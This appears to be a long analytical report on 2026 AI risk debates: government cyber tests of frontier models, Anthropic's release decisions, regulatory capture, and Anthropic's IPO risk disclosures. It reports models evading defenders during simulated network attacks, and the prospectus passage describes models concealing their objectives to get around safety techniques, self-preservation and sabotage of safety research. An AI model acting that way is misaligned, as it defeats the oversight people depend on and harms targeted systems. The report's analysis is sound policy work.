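Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that it was not just lucky, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time.

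### What the tests imply for real attacks

AISI stresses in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. The results therefore apply to someone who has stolen the model, bypassed its safeguards or obtained unusually free access. They don't show what an ordinary customer could do, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a determined criminal.

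The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it. In a real company, security staff might notice the attack and stop it. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra had improved much less at hiding than at attacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular thought the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as a more secure network, so the two testers may well have set different standards.

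A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 explains that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two stages separately. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

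To see how much these conditions matter, suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting a foothold in a real company, a 95% chance of taking over the network from there, and a 50% chance of avoiding the defenders for long enough. Its overall chance of success is 9.5% (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5). AISI's test mainly concerns the second figure, and the other two are invented. An attacker who tried 100 such companies would still expect nine or ten successes, and at the median price in AISI's test, the attempts would cost less than $20,000 in total.

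AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is right about the models' abilities, since more time or better instructions might let them do more. But their success rate could be lower against real companies, which may have defenders and won't give them initial access.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. When models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In December, Geo News listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European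 Commission and a UK government department. There is no sign so far, however, of the severe damage to economies and national security that Anthropic warned about in April.

### Why Anthropic released a similar model in June

On June 9, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. It had not made the underlying model less capable; Epoch AI reported that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity benchmarks. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had instead become more confident in its safeguards. When its filters blocked a high-risk answer from Fable 5, the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered in its place. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

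The AI researcher Gary Marcus saw a familiar trick, which he summed up in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Amodei and Clark had co-written OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos warning. The June release also came just over a week after the company confidentially filed for its share offering.

Marcus leaves out what Anthropic had said in April. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to release models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It said it would first try those safeguards on a less risky Opus model. The June release followed this published plan. The filters also had a commercial cost, because Anthropic expected them to block some harmless requests from paying customers.

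But Anthropic had not said how good the safeguards needed to be, so it could decide when it had met its own condition. It had tested the filters extensively against jailbreaks, but it was about to sell shares, which gave it a strong reason to find that its product was ready. Anthropic had also said on May 22 that people could not verify and fix flaws as fast as AI was finding them, and the 150 organisations it added on June 2 had only a week before the public release. If the filters failed, attackers could use many flaws that had not yet been fixed.

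On balance, the release fits Anthropic's account better than Marcus's, because the company had said what needed to change and then changed it. But Marcus's suspicion would be much harder to defend if Anthropic had set a measurable standard in April and let an outsider decide whether the filters met it.

### How to tell a false warning from one that people heeded

Marcus observed that, two months after the panic about Mythos, the world had not ended. But a warning can fail to come true because it was wrong or because people acted on it, and two months without a catastrophe do little to show which.

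Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is correct. If the warning is false, there is a 99% chance that no disaster happens. If it is correct but people take good precautions, that chance is 80%. After a period with precautions and no disaster, the probability that the warning was correct falls only slightly, to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.495), or about 45%. But if people take no precautions, and the chance of avoiding disaster when the warning is correct is only 20%, the probability falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.495), or about 17%.

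The most useful evidence comes from cases where the precautions did not apply. GPT-2 was a fairly good test, because from November 2019 anyone could download the full model and use it without supervision. The harm OpenAI feared did not occur on a scale that worried Altman afterwards. The staged release also did little to protect people against fake text, since OpenAI's detector was not good enough to use alone.

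Claims about the danger of Mythos Preview have not been tested as clearly. Sceptics point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, though it performed about as well on cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and that many of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. On newer tests, the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5's release is therefore some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show much about a model with Mythos Preview's abilities.

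Project Glasswing's precautions removed a real danger, at least in part, because software makers fixed flaws that had been there for decades. The fixes don't prove that criminals would have found those flaws soon, or that the damage would have been severe, but they are better evidence of a benefit than OpenAI could offer for holding back GPT-2.

Tests with the safeguards off avoid much of this problem because they measure what a model can do, regardless of precautions in the outside world. AISI's results are therefore the best evidence that Anthropic was not bluffing about its model's abilities. They also support its April prediction that such abilities would soon spread, since another company's models had solved a harder range by December.

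Models that anyone can download will provide a harder test of Anthropic's warning. The AI Security Institute found that these models trailed the leading closed ones in cybersecurity by as much as 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap has not widened, a downloadable model with Mythos Preview's abilities should exist by about February 2027, and its developer will not be able to stop people from removing its safeguards. If serious attacks still do not increase, Anthropic will have been right about the capability but will have overstated the harm. If they increase mainly against organisations that have not fixed their software, the warning will have been right and the head start worth having.

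## Do the warnings shape regulation or distract from present harms?

Some critics expect developers' warnings to frighten governments into writing rules that only the largest companies can meet. Others think talk of extinction keeps governments from dealing with harms AI already causes through surveillance, warfare, lost jobs and polluting data centres. Both criticisms are about the warnings' effects, so either could be right even if the developers are sincere.

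### How a safety rule can help the companies it restrains

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. Fixed compliance costs can cause this. If a law requires $10 million of testing and legal work a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. The large company may dislike the cost but still benefit, because some of its competitors will give up.

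A law might require developers to monitor their users, or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A company that releases an open model, whose weights anyone can download, can't do either, however rich it is. Anthropic can, because Claude runs on computers that it or its partners control.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask for expert help, and the dominant companies have much of that expertise.

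In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules can also attract sincere support. Baptists backed laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking, while bootleggers backed them because they shut down legal competition. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. None of them had to lie, and the Baptists may have been right about alcohol. An AI company can have both motives at once if it fears the technology and also expects to profit from rules about it.

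Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z. He called the Baptists naive and the bootleggers cynical, and said that the bootleggers win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis that was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks are now much larger. He also thought that anyone who is paid to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, an investor in AI start-ups who campaigns against regulating them is probably a bootlegger too. a16z has used the same argument to explain why it built its own political programme.

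In October 2023, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by DailyAI. He feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of everything people read and watch online. LeCun worked for Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models, so his employer also stood to gain from the argument.

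The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar charge that month. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He favoured "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing would crush innovation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a later letter in The Batch, he listed several incentives for fearmongering but added that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

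A statement from OpenAI itself partly supports these critics. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said of the company's decision to stop sharing how its models worked that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This is unusually direct evidence of mixed motives, although it concerns OpenAI's own secrecy and not the laws it wanted.

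In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark called this "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei replied in part that the California law Anthropic had backed exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

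### What the companies did about actual bills

If large developers issue warnings to achieve regulatory capture, they should support rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Their record on legislation only partly fits this prediction.

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He also said that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". A year later, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Most start-ups would have been exempt, so a large company that wanted protection from small ones had a good reason to support it.

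OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, of OpenAI, wrote to the bill's author that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of penalties that could apply before a model had harmed anyone. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he feared it would burden the state's AI companies, and he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive as the large ones it covered.

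In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a comparable federal agreement. New York's RAISE Act was tougher at first, and Clark worried publicly that its fines might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version the governor agreed to sign that December, which was much closer to California's law. Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the laws Anthropic helped to pass.

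The companies also disagreed about whether states should make these rules at all. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on frontier AI. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that summer, Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate dropped the idea.

Political spending is similarly split. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to help candidates who favoured light regulation. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The group soon announced it would campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

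By early 2026, more money was backing weaker rules than stronger ones. This could also be capture, since a company can serve its interests by keeping regulation weak. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, though they have often exploited existing ones. It predicts that many other groups, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, will press a central AI regulator to protect them from AI.

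The capture theory fits Anthropic better than its rivals, because Anthropic has backed several laws. The state laws mostly require large developers to disclose things that Anthropic already disclosed, so the extra burden falls mainly on other large companies. This may well give Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI and Meta, but it is much harder to see how it would give one over start-ups that the main requirements don't cover.

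### Would an aviation-style regulator favour the largest companies?

The 2026 proposals leave more room for regulatory capture than the disclosure laws do. In June, Amodei argued that AI now resembled cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. He said Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency because rules written before the risks were clear might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.

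Under his plan, a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The government could block a model only over the four dangers covered by the tests, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for this proposal and another on job losses.

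Axios reported in July that Hassabis and Altman also wanted outside tests of frontier models. Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would supervise it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. Altman preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and could deny them access to frontier models. Critics made the same point about all three, that the largest developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

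Amodei's computing-power threshold would exempt most start-ups, which answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help a developer whose open model is above the threshold. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A strict regulator might therefore never approve a powerful open model. This would suit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. But a regulator with no commercial interest might make the same decision on safety grounds, so damage to open-source developers would not by itself show that Anthropic had captured the regulator.

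Hassabis's plan seems more vulnerable, because the companies would fund the body that judges them. But Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* is right that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. Some competitors of the largest developers have also asked governments to intervene. A useful test is whether a rule reduces the danger enough to justify the loss of competition, whatever the motives of the people who proposed it.

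### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, believes the warnings of September 2026 drew attention to the wrong risks. She told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist now. Her main example was AI that armed forces already use to kill people. She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or its models' recent hacking.

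Kayser-Bril makes this argument by contrasting AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by saying that more research was needed. In his account, AI companies have introduced a new tactic by flooding the debate with possible future harms. He notes that European politicians negotiating the AI Act in 2023 were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement about extinction and praised voluntary rules written by AI companies. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. The warnings may have contributed to that push, but governments also weaken laws because of concerns about growth or ordinary lobbying. The EU still adopted the Act in 2024, with rules on present uses of AI such as screening job applicants.

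El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more broadly that fear of superintelligence is an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of economic power. He thinks this fear diverts money and political attention, lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and persuades the public to accept present harms to avoid an apocalypse. He bases this partly on the claim that nobody has observed AI with autonomous strategic awareness. That claim is harder to maintain after the hacking incidents of July 2026, but his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on it.

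The evidence from developers' own warnings is mixed. Amodei's June essay covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and, at length, job losses, for which it proposes wage insurance, incentives for companies not to lay people off and perhaps a universal basic income. His September essay used the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, which drew attention to one of the incidents that, according to Shoker's argument, the companies would rather avoid. But the June essay treats public hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic fears, and its discussion of weapons is mostly about fully autonomous ones that might obey unlawful orders. Shoker could fairly say that this leaves out a lot of what AI is doing now.

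Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives who want to regulate themselves dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws about future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

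They find the argument largely unsupported. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, so talk of extinction is not needed to explain AI executives' influence. Companies still respond to present harms that threaten their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes around the time he vetoed SB 1047.

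Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is zero-sum, since a person who starts to worry about one danger from AI may worry more about the others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, money a developer spends on removing bias from its training data might do nothing about existential risk. Their examples show that talk of extinction has not crowded out everything else, but they can't show how many laws about present harms politicians would have passed without it, which is the main point in dispute.

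### Three experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public with three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results later.

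One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks from AI. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

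The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the study did not report that measure.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | — | +0.36 | +0.07 |
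| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | — | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If warnings distract people, the last three rows should be negative. The only negative figure there is the fall of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if no effect were real. After they corrected for this, the May result just missed the usual standard for significance, and it did not recur in June, when participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Only the two increases in the first row and the increase of 0.18 in the second remained clearly significant after the correction. So in February, people who read about catastrophe became slightly more worried about present harms too.

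In the June study, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people have trouble staying focused on the risk of extinction partly because they avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't easily connect the danger to their own lives.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about deepfakes or unemployment, but they don't cover years of such headlines or people who control budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' time. A legislature can pass only so many bills in a session, so it could neglect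 present harms even if every voter still cared about them. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to compare how similar governments spent their time and money before and after prominent warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it, among other figures, but these don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

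### Attacked from opposite sides

President Trump dismissed the warnings for almost the opposite reason. On September 14, 2026, he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and denied that AI would take over and destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He compared the fear to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. The Associated Press reported that he called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's science council, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had made the debate starkly personal.

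Trump and Sacks worry that the warnings will produce too much regulation, while Shoker and Kayser-Bril worry that present harms will get too little. Both could be right if governments wrote strict rules for future models and ignored what companies and armies do with current ones. But anyone who makes both complaints has to explain why the warnings would lead lawmakers to regulate future models and neglect current uses. Criticism from both camps also doesn't show that the developers' claims are true.

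*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump also asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation. A company might fear the technology, or want a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. It might expect regulation anyway and prefer to help write it. A careful company might also want everyone to bear costs that it already pays. An executive with any of these motives would give much the same speech, so the speech is poor evidence for any of them. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, or opposing one that matched its own warnings. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 comes close to the second case, although its stated preference for federal rules may explain it.

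Trump's words are also a poor guide to what his government does. Axios reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave AI entirely alone. In the summer of 2026, they intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because they feared cyberattacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency created under President Biden, also continued to evaluate some companies' models. The administration called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, but it was willing to act on a danger it could test. Two interventions are limited evidence, but they suggest that a working exploit may do more to persuade a sceptical government than written warnings about extinction.

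## Do developers tell investors and their own staff the same thing?

The documents that a company writes to sell its shares are a useful check on what it says elsewhere, because investors who feel misled can sue, while voters who feel misled by an AI executive can do little. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the form that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Most of it is a prospectus, which describes the business and its risks.

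Anthropic told investors about much the same dangers as it tells the public, but with less emphasis. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have described more fear inside their companies than either company usually expresses publicly.

### Why lawyers list every danger

A risk factor is an entry in a prospectus about something that could make the shares lose value. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or misled them by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

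Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $60 and a court blamed the whole fall on a danger that the company had left out, buyers could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Listing a danger that never materialises costs very little by comparison, so lawyers include every danger they can think of.

The length of a company's list of risk factors is poor evidence of how worried it is. Risk factors fill about 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. But Quantinuum used 50,400 words, and its product, quantum computers, is not generally thought to threaten human extinction. Most of the length probably comes from legal caution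 about a new technology and an unusual company.

A company that warns something "could" happen when it already has may be misleading people, even if every word is literally true. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders *might* misuse its users' data, because the investors alleged that Facebook already knew of such misuse.

The SEC does not vouch for Anthropic's prospectus, and the company had to state on the cover that no regulator had judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. The threat of a lawsuit gives Anthropic a reason to be truthful, but no independent party has tested its models on investors' behalf.

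### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm on their own because they are misaligned or tend to preserve themselves.

It also described a danger within the company's own operations. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of future models. The company added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

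This is an awkward admission for a company selling shares, because it means that Anthropic may know less about its product as the product becomes more powerful. But Anthropic's public risk reports had already listed evaluation awareness as a weakness in its argument that its models are safe, so investors and the public got much the same message on this point.

Anthropic also warned that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the entire insurance industry, could cover. Warning about a smaller, uninsured disaster may hurt a company's share price more than warning about extinction. Extinction would make Anthropic's shares worthless, but it would do the same to everything else an investor could have bought, so the risk gives a purely selfish investor no reason to choose a different share. A disaster that killed 10,000 people and left the courts working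 could bankrupt Anthropic while most other companies carried on.

Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the website The State of AI pointed out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. It predicted that Anthropic would describe extinction as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was half right, because Anthropic did mention existential risk outright. But Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a passage about models developing too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The harms named in that passage are safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and damage to Anthropic's reputation and business.

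Safety also appears in Anthropic's prospectus as a reason to buy shares. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and said they had started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay notes that the company presents the share offering itself as a step towards reducing AI's risks.

On the cover of its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and the founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic therefore gave investors fair warning that others would decide how much profit to give up for safety, but less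 help in estimating the amount. According to a summary published with The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear.

### Quieter than the essays

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the filing. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also thinks Anthropic understates how much it would be willing to pay for safety.

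This contrasts with Amodei's essays. In September he had warned publicly that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within a year. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor told only that AI "could" pose existential risks can't tell whether the company puts the probability at 25% or one in a million.

Mowshowitz is right about the emphasis, but "downplaying" may suggest more deceit than there was. The essays were public, so potential investors could read them. Lawyers also tend to tone down everything in a prospectus, including the good news. Still, the quieter tone is some evidence against the theory that companies talk about extinction to attract investors. If Anthropic believed such talk helped sell shares, the prospectus would have been an obvious place for more of it.

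The biggest difference between audiences concerns recursive self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, achieving it is the company's core business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Five weeks later, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a law with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The two positions can be consistent, since such a law could still allow a good deal of automation, and a company can honestly intend to race until a law stops everyone. But if Mowshowitz's reading is right, Anthropic told investors that its success depended on something very close to what Amodei wanted to restrict.

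Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Anthropic promised investors the embedded outside evaluators that Amodei had announced in September, but treated the rest of his plan as a job for the whole industry. This is consistent with what Anthropic tells the public about pauses. The same position might reassure an investor and would disappoint a safety campaigner.

### A warning that changed in eight days

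Anthropic amended the filing several times before it sold any shares. In the first amendment, on November 2, it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10, it amended the filing again to say it had met the definition, based on expected rather than observed effects.

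The rewording matters because, under the rule about hypothetical warnings, it would have been risky for Anthropic to tell investors that it "may" meet the threshold once it had decided that it did. METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on November 5, between the two amendments. Outsiders can't tell whether that estimate, new internal figures or the lawyers prompted the change.

Securities law probably did more than Anthropic's own reporting schedule to make the company disclose an important safety judgement quickly. Anthropic's next risk report might have been months away, but the company could not safely sell shares with a prospectus it knew to be out of date. That pressure is strongest during an offering, although a listed company still has to file regular reports.

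The disclosure was also good news for some investors, because AI that greatly speeds up research is very valuable if it puts a company ahead of its competitors, even though it is dangerous if safeguards fall behind. Rijo reports that Anthropic also disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Investors could reasonably conclude that Anthropic expected to keep growing very fast, regardless of what it was telling governments about a slower pace.

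Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic proposed to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Five days later they fell below their $83 IPO price before the market opened, as Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported. They closed at $91.88 on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). We can infer almost nothing about investors' views of the company's safety from two weeks of large price swings.

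### OpenAI has not yet had to publish

The same comparison isn't possible for OpenAI because it has no public prospectus. It filed a confidential draft in June 2026, which US rules let it keep private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

In September, Altman ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that, with so much happening in safety, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on working out how the industry and governments could cooperate.

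A company that gives up a huge sum of money for safety deserves some credit, but OpenAI was also raising money privately. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December 1 the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion and at least $1.4 trillion it had planned in September, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Altman spoke before the cut, so weak demand doesn't show that his explanation was false, but it does mean the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it first appeared to.

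OpenAI's private investors presumably receive documents describing its risks, but the public can't read them. US law forbids fraud in private sales too. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders will know much more about what it tells governments and customers than about what it tells its investors.

### What staff say in public

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard them express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his statement and two replies from colleagues who stayed.

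If Coxon is right, executives tone their warnings down for the public, the opposite of what someone would expect if the warnings were advertising. Listeners have only his word for what people said in private. But Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that people there do believe AI could kill everyone. His reply confirms that people at the company have this fear, but not necessarily that executives hide it.

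Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covered the coming decade, and he added that Anthropic was "trying its best". According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he judged that current models pose a low risk, which is close to the company's published ratings. His comments give no sign that Anthropic's alignment specialists disagreed with what the company was telling the public about its current models.

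The other reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that may be more capable than its supervisors). He wrote that human extinction or something similarly bad could happen within the next few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Senior staff may be more worried because they see more of the evidence, which would be alarming, or because they were already worried when they joined. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about AI, and they probably hired people who shared that worry. The earliest employees have had the most time to rise, so senior staff could be the most worried people in the company even if nothing they saw at work had changed their minds.

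David Robinson's departure from OpenAI raises a more specific concern about claims of control, because he led the writing of the company's safety reports. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that by early October he had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

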